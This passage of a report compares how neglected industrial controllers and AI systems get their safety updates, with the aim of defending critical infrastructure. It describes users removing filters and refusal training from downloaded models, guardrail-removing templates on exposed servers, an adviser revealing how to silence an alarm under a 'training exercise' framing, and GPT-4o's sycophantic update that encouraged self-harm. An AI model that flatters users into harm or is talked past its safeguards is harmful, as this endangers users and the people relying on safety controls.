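A developer can't force updates onto downloaded copies of an open-weight model, even if they aren't built into a machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, because it had released the weights to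 the public and users were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

If someone found a similar flaw in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could take the weights down from its page and publish corrected ones. Withdrawing a model makes it harder to get, but according to Casper and colleagues, no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. Each user would have to hear about the correction, download it and replace the old file. OpenAI couldn't contact them all, because the developer of an open-weight model generally doesn't know who its users are or what they use the model for.

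External filters have a related weakness. When the model runs on the developer's servers, every request passes through any filter the developer has put there. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, which Casper and colleagues call trivial. A contractor at the waterworks might leave the filter out with no bad intent, because it slows the answers or keeps blocking legitimate questions about chlorine. The developer's later improvements to the filter would then have no effect there.

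Users can also train a downloaded model further to remove the refusals its developer trained into it, and they have published thousands of text models altered for this purpose. The precedent therefore fits these models imperfectly, since the concern with a PLC is that nobody will touch the protections, while the owner of a downloaded model may weaken them on the first day. But in both cases only the owner can install an improvement, and PLC owners have a poor record of doing so.

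### Patching a model on someone else's device

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), published before language models were in wide use, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine-learning systems. Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure those systems.

The paper, by Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft, compares machine learning with ordinary software, which has a routine for repairs. On "Patch Tuesday", companies such as Microsoft release fixes, and customers install them according to their own policies. For machine learning, the team gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft suspended after people corrupted it with bad data. They warned that suspension might not be possible for systems "deployed on the edge", meaning on devices away from the developer's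 servers. They also found it unclear what guidelines applied to patching a vulnerable model, or how anyone would confirm that the patched model performed as well as the old one and no longer had the same weakness.

That warning came from the team's own reasoning, not from the interviewees. The team suggests that the organisations it sampled may not have had physical products such as cars or drones. The interviews are better evidence of how organisations assign responsibility. One respondent said their company bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Schraven's logistics company expected much the same of its suppliers.

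Some of this has changed since 2020. A developer can now roll back a hosted model, as OpenAI did, and the FDA has a procedure for approving changes to medical AI in advance. The agencies advise plant owners to update regularly, but that is far less than a fixed schedule of patches like Microsoft's Patch Tuesday. The situation has changed least for downloaded models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed the uncontrolled spread of these models among the defining challenges of managing their risks.

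### How long AI systems stay in service

Dodson and colleagues measured how long PLC firmware stays unchanged, but no published study appears to have done the same for an AI system's safety settings. The data on AI come from scans of exposed servers, download counts and registers of authorised products, none of which track settings over time.

The nearest equivalent to the PLC scans is SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, an investigation with the scanning company Censys that The Hacker News (2026) covered in January. Over 293 days, the two companies found 175,108 internet-facing servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own hardware. More than a third of the servers appeared only once. Many installations are probably brief experiments, although a home server whose internet address changes could also look like one that has vanished. About 23,000 servers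 kept reappearing, like infrastructure that somebody depends on, and these produced roughly three quarters of all the observations.

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families, in that order, by every count SentinelOne used. The ranking doesn't show how old the models were, because a family such as Llama covers several years of releases. The scan also recorded the standing instructions on some servers, and at least 201 servers used a ready-made template that removes safety guardrails. Records like these could be used to check whether a server's instructions change over time, which would be the AI equivalent of the firmware study. SentinelOne didn't report such a check, and 293 days would be a short period for one.

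Download counts are limited evidence that older models remain popular. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists total downloads up to 23 May 2026 from Hugging Face, the main site for open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from July 2024, had 152.4 million, the most of any model in its size class. The still older Llama-2-7b had 31.2 million. These are totals since release, so they don't show how many people downloaded the models recently or how many still run them. Lambert and Brand warn that bots and automated tests inflate the numbers by downloading the same model repeatedly. But a company that downloads a model once and copies it to its own machines counts only once, so if the waterworks ran its adviser offline for eight years, it would appear as a single download in the first year.

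Download counts are most inflated for the oldest models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports a disproportionate number of downloads of models from before 2023 and attributes them to outdated automatic software that keeps loading models without any meaningful use. To correct for this, the paper counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. That is sensible for measuring popularity, but it makes the corrected data useless for this question, because it excludes people who chose an old model as well as the bots. The outdated software is itself a small example of neglect, since somebody set it up years ago and apparently nobody has updated it, but it is test software, so it is weak evidence about safety settings.

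Alshahrani found that 60.5 percent of the 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of medical AI products dated from 2023 or later, and only 42 from before 2016. Even if hospitals had kept every one of these products, very few could yet have reached the age of the waterworks' old PLC.

### The objection that owners will replace AI first

All this would matter much less if owners replaced their AI every two or three years, and there is evidence that people do move on from models quickly. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 scientific papers that cited them. A model's lifespan, defined as the time its use stays above half its peak, was 23 percent shorter for each later year of release. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of 2023 models peaked after about a year and a half.

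Commercial users can switch even faster. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. Their data cover only the ten busiest open models each month, so "zero" means that no Meta model was in the top ten. Users of hosted models may have to switch because providers retire the models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found 1,348 papers whose closed models from major providers had all since been shut down.

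These figures describe people who can switch models easily. A scientist chooses a model for each new paper, and a developer on OpenRouter may only have to change a name in a request. The owner of a PLC with a built-in model has to replace the PLC or install new firmware, and Dodson and colleagues saw few owners do either. Trišović also notes that models embedded in standard research pipelines may stay in use without anyone citing them, and that people can run archived open weights indefinitely.

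Rapid turnover of models elsewhere could even make things worse for a model inside a long-lived machine. If interest in a typical model peaks after 18 months and the machine lasts ten years, then for most of that time researchers will have largely stopped using the model and its developer will have little commercial reason to support it.

The objection is therefore strong for the waterworks' adviser, which is easy to replace, but much weaker for a model inside a PLC or a scanner, because the owner will decide when to replace the machine for reasons unrelated to the model.

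Owners who replace the model may still keep the old safety settings. When the waterworks buys a better model for its adviser, the contractor will probably copy over the standing instructions, the guard's threshold and the list of permitted tools, since they are only text and numbers and nobody has complained about them. There is no data on how often this happens. Instructions that kept the old model away from unsafe doses may not have the same effect on the new one, and someone would have to test the new model to find out.

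## The case that AI safety settings can be changed without retraining

The waterworks could avoid many of these obstacles by renting its AI adviser instead of installing it on site. The model would run in a provider's data centre and operators would use it over the internet, so nobody would have to bring a USB stick to the site to update it. The provider's servers would also hold most of the safety configuration, including the filters, the thresholds and much of the instruction text, separately from the model's weights.

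Updating ten thousand PLCs requires a separate installation on each one, and few owners carry theirs out. A provider can change a filter on a hosted model once, and every customer's next question goes through the new filter. Customers have nothing to install, so careless ones get the change as soon as careful ones do.

Providers do update models already in service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o during its first year in ChatGPT, each involving further training. A company that can replace the weights every two or three months can presumably edit a threshold or a paragraph of instructions more often than that. On this view, the record of PLC firmware has little bearing on AI services, because owners have to update PLCs themselves, whereas the provider updates an AI service for its users.

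### From a complaint to a new rule

Suppose an operator finds that the rented adviser will explain how to silence the low-chlorine alarm if the question mentions a training exercise. The operator reports this, and an engineer at the provider confirms it by asking the same question. Without changing the main model, the engineer could add a sentence to the standing instructions, or add a rule to the guard model so that it blocks questions about disabling alarms whatever reason the user gives.

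The engineer writes the rule and runs it on a stored collection of questions, including some it should block and many more it should let through. The first draft also blocks questions about how to test the alarm, which operators ask every week, so the engineer narrows the wording and tries again. A colleague reviews the result. The provider then runs the new rule in shadow mode, applying it to real questions alongside the old rule without changing what users see, and staff read the questions on which the two rules give different results. If the new rule works well, the provider enforces it for a small share of customers, watches for complaints, and then extends it to everyone. The provider keeps the old rule on file so that it can switch back, which is called a rollback, if the new one turns out to block something important.

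A PLC patch goes through similar steps, but several firms carry them out, and the patch can stall when one has to wait for another. With a hosted model, one company writes, tests and installs the rule. The only handover is the operator's report, and the process can still fail there if the operator rephrases the question and keeps working without reporting the problem.

### Leaving the model alone and updating what surrounds it

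Even a company that runs its own model can find it hard to replace. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, drew on a full-access study of deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and found that other software often depended on a model's outputs following a particular pattern. Suppose a program stores a model's scores for photographs and compares new photographs with old ones. A retrained model may score the same photograph differently, so engineers have to run both models until they have collected enough new scores. According to Evtimov and colleagues, delays like this stopped engineers from issuing urgent fixes, and exploitable flaws in the models often persisted for long periods.

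PLC firmware is hard to replace for much the same reason. Evtimov and colleagues dealt with the problem by separating protection from the model's own task. They left the model unchanged and surrounded it with defensive programs that engineers could update quickly when someone found a new attack. They report that this was more scalable and adaptable than making the model resistant, but they give no measurements of the time saved. They also found that methods for screening a model's inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models themselves. A team may therefore release a fix faster by putting it in a weaker part of the system, but a faster release does not ensure that the fix works.

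Uber has since built a guard on the same principle. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how the guard checks messages to and from the company's customer-facing AI agents, which are language models that can use tools, for example to book a ride. Each agent has a written list of requests it should handle and can also have a list of requests it should refuse. A separate language model reads these lists and the user's message, then decides whether to allow or block the message. The same model checks the agent's reply before the user sees it.

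Uber also tried training a classifier on examples for each agent. The classifier did well on agents in its training data but worse on new agents or when the permitted requests changed, so the company would have had to retrain it periodically. For those changes, the guard it chose needs only new text. Pal and colleagues measured how much the text matters, using a benchmark of ordinary messages, attacks, and harmless requests outside the agent's job, such as asking a banking assistant to book a hotel. Every row below uses the same guard model.

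| Text given to the guard model | Attacks blocked | Off-topic requests blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| List of permitted requests | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| The same list after one revision | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| List of forbidden requests only | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

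One round of edits to the guard's list of permitted requests, without retraining, cut the share of off-topic requests that got through from 16.7 to 6.5 percent and barely changed the number of legitimate messages blocked. Overall accuracy rose from 85.7 percent with the general description to 95.9 percent with the revised list. A list of forbidden requests was a poor substitute because a sensible request to the wrong agent doesn't look like an attack. The benchmark's labels come from the same list of permitted requests that the guard uses, so the guard probably scores higher than it would against independently written labels. Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1 percent and a false-allow rate below 2 percent on real traffic.

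Uber treats each new version of a list as a configuration change. When a list goes live, the system stores a frozen copy that later edits to the original don't affect. To change the live list, an engineer clones it, edits the clone and tests it on clear-cut cases, attacks and a sample of real traffic. The examples that prompted the edit don't count towards the result. An independent human reviewer has to approve every activation. The new list then goes through shadow mode and a limited release, and if it does worse than the old one, Uber keeps or restores the old copy. Attack patterns that concern all the agents are kept in one central list, so when someone adds a pattern found in one agent, the others get it too.

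The guard checks only the user's input and the agent's final reply. It doesn't inspect the agent's actions in between, so it would suit the waterworks' adviser, which only answers questions, better than a system that can change a dose.

The guard runs on Qwen3, an open-weight model that Uber hosts itself because models hosted elsewhere responded too slowly. Qwen3's developer can't update Uber's copy, but Uber can rewrite the lists at any time because it has the engineers, test sets and procedure to do so. The waterworks could download the same model, but it would have none of these resources for rewriting the lists.

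### Restricting or withdrawing a model

Sometimes a new filter isn't enough, and the provider has to limit the model or withdraw it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early framework for restricting models already in service. It lists five kinds of restriction, which a provider can combine: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. In one invented scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on user requests, and someone uses the extra capacity to run AI agents against a small nation's government. The company then brings back a limit for everyone except pre-approved customers in fields such as emergency services.

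The framework has four stages, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from computer security. The provider prepares for incidents, monitors the model, restricts it when something goes wrong, and then repairs it and restores the service. Preparation includes planning for customers, because a shutdown can break every product built on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that neither had been available long enough for many people to depend on it. They worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers built more on them, so they recommended agreeing on fallbacks in advance and using contracts that give the provider the right to restrict a model. The framework excludes open-source models because their developers mostly can't enforce restrictions.

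Some AI providers' terms already allow for urgent model retirements. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires most generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Microsoft reserves the right to an emergency retirement if a model on its Foundry service has a security or compliance problem.

Smaller repairs can be very quick. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a way to attack ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a way to hijack the agent, so some of the repair may have been ordinary software work. By that December, OpenAI was looking for such flaws continuously. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for weaknesses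 in the agent in its Atlas browser, so that staff can patch them before criminals use them.

None of these repairs involved withdrawing a dangerous model that many businesses relied on, which is the decision O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to find hard. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but the model had not been released, so no customer depended on it yet.

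### Hosted models have end dates

An old PLC keeps running after its maker stops supporting it, but requests to a hosted model fail once the provider retires it. The main providers publish retirement dates, for example in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

| Provider | Time in service | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 12 to 15 months for models from 2025 | Some partner platforms set their own dates |
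| OpenAI | 16 months for GPT-5, 29 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o | Some customers may be able to get dedicated capacity after the shutdown date |
| Microsoft | Normally 18 months, with no extensions | Customers' fine-tuned versions can last longer |
| Google, as of December 2025 | At least about a year for its main models | The dates are the earliest possible, so a model may last longer |

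Notice periods vary too. Anthropic and Microsoft give customers at least 60 days. OpenAI's general rule is six months, but for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it lists a notice date only three months before shutdown. The same model can have different end dates on different services. Microsoft scheduled GPT-4.1 to retire on 14 October 2026, while OpenAI plans to keep it on its own service until 14 January 2027.

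Anthropic's models have tended to be retired sooner. Counting from the dates in their names, Claude 3 Haiku was in service for about 25 months and Claude Opus 4.1 for 12. Copies of GPT-4o that customers have fine-tuned (trained further for their own purposes) are among the longest-lived hosted models. Microsoft will run some of these until October 2027, more than three years after the date of the version they started from, but a typical PLC stays in service far longer.

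An end date limits how old a hosted model can get, but it doesn't keep the model up to date. Microsoft doesn't change a model's weights after the model becomes generally available, and its security patches to the software that runs the model don't affect the outputs. A weakness in the weights can therefore remain for 18 months unless someone adds a filter or Microsoft retires the model early.

Providers also did not introduce these retirement dates mainly for safety. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. It lists safety risks among the downsides of retirement, and it hopes to make past models available again at some point. If computing capacity became plentiful enough, hosted models might stay in service much longer than they do now.

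### When a fast change does harm

Changing a system for everyone at once is risky because a mistake spreads as quickly as a fix. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored early reactions over the weekend and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited its standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

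The harmful version came from retraining rather than a settings change, and editing the instructions was the quickest remedy. But OpenAI had already done the sort of testing that should catch such problems. Its stored evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead. Each change in the update had looked beneficial separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Filters and instructions could go wrong in the same way, since providers can also edit those one at a time.

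A settings change in ordinary software has done serious damage. CrowdStrike sells security software for Windows and other systems, and it updates that software in two ways. New versions of the program, which include its AI models, go through extensive testing and a staged release, and customers can stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, the company sends out small configuration files that describe suspicious behaviour for the program to look for. In July 2024 it did not stage the release of these files, and customers had much less control over them. CrowdStrike was thus updating its models slowly and its settings quickly, much as Evtimov and colleagues recommend.

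At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) emphasises that such files contain configuration data and no code. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the 20 values the program supplied for a certain kind of check and the 21 specified in the check's definition. Nobody had noticed the mismatch since the check was introduced in February, because every earlier file, including those used in testing, accepted any value in the 21st position. The new file was the first to check for a specific value there, so the program tried to read a value that didn't exist. The tool that validates files before release was also built to expect 21 values, so it passed the file.

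CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file had by then affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Ten days later, about 99 percent of the usual number of Windows installations were online again.

ChatGPT users got the older model back without doing anything, but withdrawing CrowdStrike's file did not revive computers that had already crashed. A hosted adviser can be rolled back as ChatGPT was, so a bad rule would probably do less lasting damage than CrowdStrike's file did, although no rollback can undo advice that an operator has already followed. The bad rule would still reach every customer at once, whereas neglected PLCs are too varied to fail together so easily. If the rule blocked all questions about chlorine alarms, every waterworks that rents the adviser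 would lose those answers.

A staged release would probably have caught CrowdStrike's error, since a crash on the first few machines would have been obvious. Testing on a small group didn't catch GPT-4o's flattery, because the people in the group liked the model. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for its configuration files and lets customers choose when and where to install them. That choice protects customers from the next faulty file, but it also allows them to postpone a good one, as PLC owners often do.

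### A connection, a supported version and a willing customer

The provider has to be able to reach the system. A plant that runs its AI on site without a constant link to the vendor loses most of the speed described here, as does anyone who downloads a model and has no team like Uber's.

The provider also has to support the version in use and store the setting that needs changing. Businesses that build on a hosted model often write their own standing instructions, which the provider doesn't maintain. OpenAI offered a feature that stored reusable instructions for these customers, but scheduled it to end on 30 November 2026 and told them to move the text into their own application code. If the waterworks' licensed chlorine limit changes, its contractor has to find and edit the line that mentions it, because the provider doesn't know the line exists.

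Customers also have to accept the change. Some ChatGPT users became so attached to GPT-4o that they campaigned to keep it. VentureBeat described one critic who saw the campaign as evidence that the model was too good at pleasing people.

Business customers can refuse a change without having to campaign against it. On Microsoft's service, a customer with a standard deployment can choose to be upgraded when a new version becomes the default, to be upgraded only when the current version expires, or to opt out of automatic upgrades. Customers who pay for reserved capacity always have to do the migration themselves. A waterworks that has tested its adviser, and would have to pay for re-approval after any change, has an understandable reason to opt out. It then keeps the version it tested until the retirement date, when the adviser stops answering unless someone has moved it to a supported version.

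## The case for limiting what an outdated system can reach

Many people who protect industrial plants now assume that some equipment will always be outdated, so they concentrate on limiting the damage it could do. At the waterworks, they would ask who can send the 2008 PLC a command, and what stops the dosing pump if a bad command arrives.

On this view, the record of neglected PLCs is mainly a reason to design AI systems so that an outdated one can't do much harm. An engineer who agreed would still update the adviser's filter when possible, but would put more work into making sure nothing dangerous happens when it fails.

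### A controller that obeys any command

Dale Peterson, an industrial security consultant, argues that patching many controllers is close to pointless. His *Should I Apply Security Patches To My ICS* (2016) gives the example of a PLC with a password that the manufacturer built in. Once the password becomes public, an attacker can use it on every PLC from that manufacturer. Even so, a patch that removes it achieves almost nothing, because this PLC also lets anyone on its network load a new control program without a password.

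Peterson calls such a device "insecure by design" because an attacker can do anything with it through its ordinary functions, without exploiting a flaw. He thinks patching one generally isn't worthwhile. The built-in password is a serious risk, but owners have limited time, and Peterson wants them to consider how much risk each additional hour or dollar would remove.

A follow-up, *Patching Insecure By Design Zones* (2016), extends the rule to the computers around the PLC. Peterson compares the attacker to a thief already inside a vault, with gold on one side and boxes of documents on the other. Locking up the documents wouldn't protect the gold. Plants make this mistake when they replace operator panels that run Windows XP but leave the PLC fully accessible on the next port of the same network switch. Peterson concedes that attackers have used operator screens and engineering workstations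 in some famous cases, and that a screen may be easier to understand than a PLC's program. But he thinks a team with engineering skills would still succeed if the plant had patched all those computers.

Ralph Langner, known for analysing the Stuxnet malware, takes a similar position. According to WaterISAC's *Vulnerability Management*, he points out that some features of Modbus and other industrial protocols will never be patched because they are legitimate. The FrostyGoop malware relied on such features.

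The argument is weaker against updates that change the design. When Siemens added authentication to its newer PLCs through firmware, the update addressed the weakness Peterson describes. Peterson also did not present barriers as a permanent substitute for better equipment. In *Insecure By Design* (2013), he describes telling clients that it is "game over" if an attacker reaches the PLCs, and advising them to plan to replace the devices within one to three years. He complained that many owners with otherwise good security had recently bought new PLCs with the same weakness.

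### Protections that take the place of a patch

If a PLC accepts commands from anyone who can reach it, the owner has to control who can reach it. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, explains how plants can use the predictability of industrial equipment to do this. The PLC at the waterworks might communicate with only three other machines: an operator's screen, an engineer's workstation and a server that stores readings. The plant can put all four on a private network and block everything else, a form of segmentation. It can also put a firewall in front of the PLC that inspects each message and drops any that match a known attack. Lee calls this virtual patching because it blocks the known attack without fixing the flaw in the PLC. Lee writes for Cisco, which sells firewalls, but still ranks installing the approved patch above all these measures.

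The firewall needs updates too, because it recognises only the attacks on its list. Updating it is much easier than updating the PLC, which can keep dosing chlorine in the meantime.

Owners often have to work out such protections for themselves. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, by Huff, Gandu and Novák, examines CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, analysts checked whether the maker had published an alternative to patching. Only 13.4 percent came with specific alternatives that a plant could apply. Another 5 percent had advice too generic to use, and the rest had either no advisory or an advisory without any alternative. The paper gives the total number of vulnerabilities as 1,391 in its methods and 1,364 in its introduction, but 13.4 percent of either is about 185.

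The team then tried to fill the gap for some of the flaws most relevant to plants. They matched each flaw to a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, looked up the listed countermeasures, and turned them into steps a plant could carry out without changing the control application. This produced 252 measures for 198 flaws. Network segmentation was by far the most common, which makes sense because nearly three quarters of the relevant flaws can be exploited without any action by a user. Staff training tended to score poorly for the same reason.

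Those scores are the researchers' own estimates of how well each measure should work. Nobody tested the measures in a plant, and Huff and colleagues list laboratory validation as future work. Most of the flaws are in software that surrounds controllers, such as Windows, browsers and network gateways. Only two entries in the catalogue were classified as industrial control software, so the results apply more to protecting the engineer's workstation than to protecting the PLC.

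Dragos, which sells monitoring and security services for industrial networks, sorts industrial flaws into "Now", "Next" and "Never". "Now" flaws need immediate action. "Next" flaws can wait for the next maintenance period if the plant uses compensating controls such as segmentation and monitoring, and "Never" flaws probably never need fixing. In a briefing for manufacturers, Dragos (2026) put 2 percent of flaws for 2025 in "Now", 71 percent in "Next" and 27 percent in "Never". Dragos' *Launched* (2026), a blog post about the same annual report, gives 3 percent for "Now", which makes the total 101. The difference is probably due to rounding, and 2 percent is the better figure to use because the company's press release also gives it.

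Dragos found that about a quarter of advisories offered neither a patch nor any other mitigation (25 percent in the blog post and 26 in the press release). It had to supply its own mitigations for 52 percent. Dragos sells this sort of advice, so it benefits from concluding that makers' advice is inadequate. Still, Huff and colleagues found a similar lack of alternatives in a different set of flaws.

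Leaving a "Next" flaw unpatched is reasonable only if the compensating control exists. Dragos found poor segmentation between the office network and the plant in 81 percent of its assessments. The assessments covered Dragos customers, who may not be typical, but many of them would apparently be relying on segmentation that doesn't work while they postpone patches.

### Deadlines that depend on exposure

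The US government has now written part of this reasoning into its patching rules. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal agencies how quickly to fix a flaw. Four factors determine the deadline:

- whether untrusted people can reach the device over a public network
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether an attacker can automate the attack
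- whether a successful attacker gains total or only partial control

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations. Rearranging them shows how much difference it makes to take a device off the public network.

| Known to be exploited | Automatable | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
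| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next major upgrade |

Removing the device from public networks extends the deadline in six of the eight cases. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the deadlines are meant to change this way when an agency disconnects a system. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) reports that CISA's first analysis of one large agency put 1 percent of its flaws in the three-day category, the most urgent, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade.

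Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. The directive doesn't bind private or municipal waterworks, and it would give them little help with an old PLC. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch.

Patrick Miller, who runs the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, applies the directive to plants that can't patch in three days. In the firm's *AI Attacks on OT* (1 December 2026), he argues that exposure is the only one of the four factors an owner controls. The waterworks can't stop criminals from using a flaw or automating an attack, but it can take its PLC off the internet. Miller wants owners to put their control systems behind a single managed entry point and treat managing that entry point as the whole job. In his view, this year's incidents point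 to reachable devices more than to unpatched ones.

Many owners are not using the control they have. Miller cites a Censys count of 134,000 industrial hosts exposed to the internet. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 20 million observable devices, evidently using a much broader definition, and reports a 332 percent increase in exposed devices and services.

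A single entry point is also an obvious target. Dragos says that 73 percent of the incidents it has ever handled involved compromised credentials for a VPN or a jump host, the machines that usually serve as such entry points. An intruder who gets past one may not need long to reach the control network. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI agents got there from a compromised perimeter in just over 16 minutes, in a laboratory test by the contractor Booz Allen. The first row of the table partly allows for this. If attackers already use a flaw, can automate the attack and gain total control, the agency has three days even if the device is not exposed.

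Even so, Miller's proposal makes the problem smaller. A waterworks with forty neglected controllers would have one gateway to keep up to date, and because the gateway is ordinary IT equipment, someone could patch it without stopping a pump. Someone would still have to be responsible for patching it. At Schraven's logistics company, nobody was sure who was responsible even for looking for new flaws.

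### Applying the same measures to AI

CISA and its partner agencies apply much of this approach to AI in their joint guidance of December 2025. They advise plants to consider whether an established tool would do the job before choosing AI. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because these models can make things up and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions.

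That advice applies to a model of any age. A waterworks that followed it would be better protected against both an outdated model and a new one that gives a bad answer on its first day. This is probably the best thing about containment, because nobody has to know when the safety settings stopped being adequate.

#### Fewer permissions

The adviser at the waterworks needs sensor readings but not access to the machines that produce them. If the plant only pushes data out, as the agencies recommend, and the adviser reads it from an intermediate store, no connection leads from the adviser back to the PLC. An attacker who takes over the adviser can make it give the operators false information but can't use it to change the dose.

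Read access needs limits too. The agencies warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents are highly valuable to attackers. The contractor may be tempted to load every site document into the adviser, since more material usually improves its answers. If the adviser's guard is outdated, anyone who can question the adviser may be able to extract this information about the plant.

#### No direct control of equipment

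The agencies want plants to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI influences control, they recommend safety thresholds and checks against other sensors.

Suppose the waterworks lets a model adjust the chlorine dose to save money. An engineer can write a minimum and a maximum into the PLC's control program, so that the PLC ignores any request outside that range. Unlike the standing instructions, this limit doesn't depend on how the model interprets it. It also stays in place if the contractor replaces the model and forgets to test the old instructions on the new one. However, like any other setting, someone has to update it if the licensed dose changes.

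#### Human confirmation

If an AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest sending those recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. The operator then sees a message such as "raise the dose by 5 percent" and decides whether to do it.

How much this protects the plant depends on the operator. The same guidance warns that staff may come to rely on AI, overlook safety information that it misses, and lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. An operator who has approved several hundred sensible recommendations will probably check the next one less carefully. If the model has become less accurate in the meantime, the confirmation step becomes less reliable just as the plant needs it more. The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. At the waterworks,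 an operator could test a water sample by hand before approving any large change.

#### A switch to turn the model off

A plant whose contract lets it switch AI features off still has to decide when to do so. The agencies recommend setting performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to a system without AI, so that nobody has to make the decision under pressure.

Someone has to notice when the model falls below the threshold. The agencies advise plants to log the AI's inputs and outputs and to give it its own identity in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from an employee's. Many plants would struggle to do this. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the industrial network in only 46 percent of its assessments. It warns that plants that install AI without monitoring may be unable to tell whether a fault came from an attack, worn equipment, the AI or an authorised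 change.

#### A return to conventional automation

Turning the model off helps only if the plant can run without it. The agencies call for failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual operation. The waterworks can do this easily, because its PLC doses the chlorine whether or not the adviser is running.

Manual operation is much harder than it sounds. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). *The Lock & Key Lounge*, an ArmorText podcast that had Miller as a guest, describes going "back to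 manual" as a pipe dream when office and plant systems fail together. The coalition, an industry group, held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations for US policy, with resilience as a central aim. Its report also calls for protections for old systems that can't be patched.

Conventional automation is a more realistic fallback, but a plant has to maintain it. If a model takes over dosing, the old control program may sit unused for years while engineers replace the pumps and sensors around it. The program could then fail when somebody switches back to it. The waterworks could prevent this by running on the old program one day a month.

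### When the danger comes in with ordinary input

A firewall protects a PLC because unusual messages stand out from the few, repetitive ones that a PLC normally receives. But a language model's ordinary input can be text about anything. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. The agencies list prompt injection among the AI-specific risks in industrial plants.

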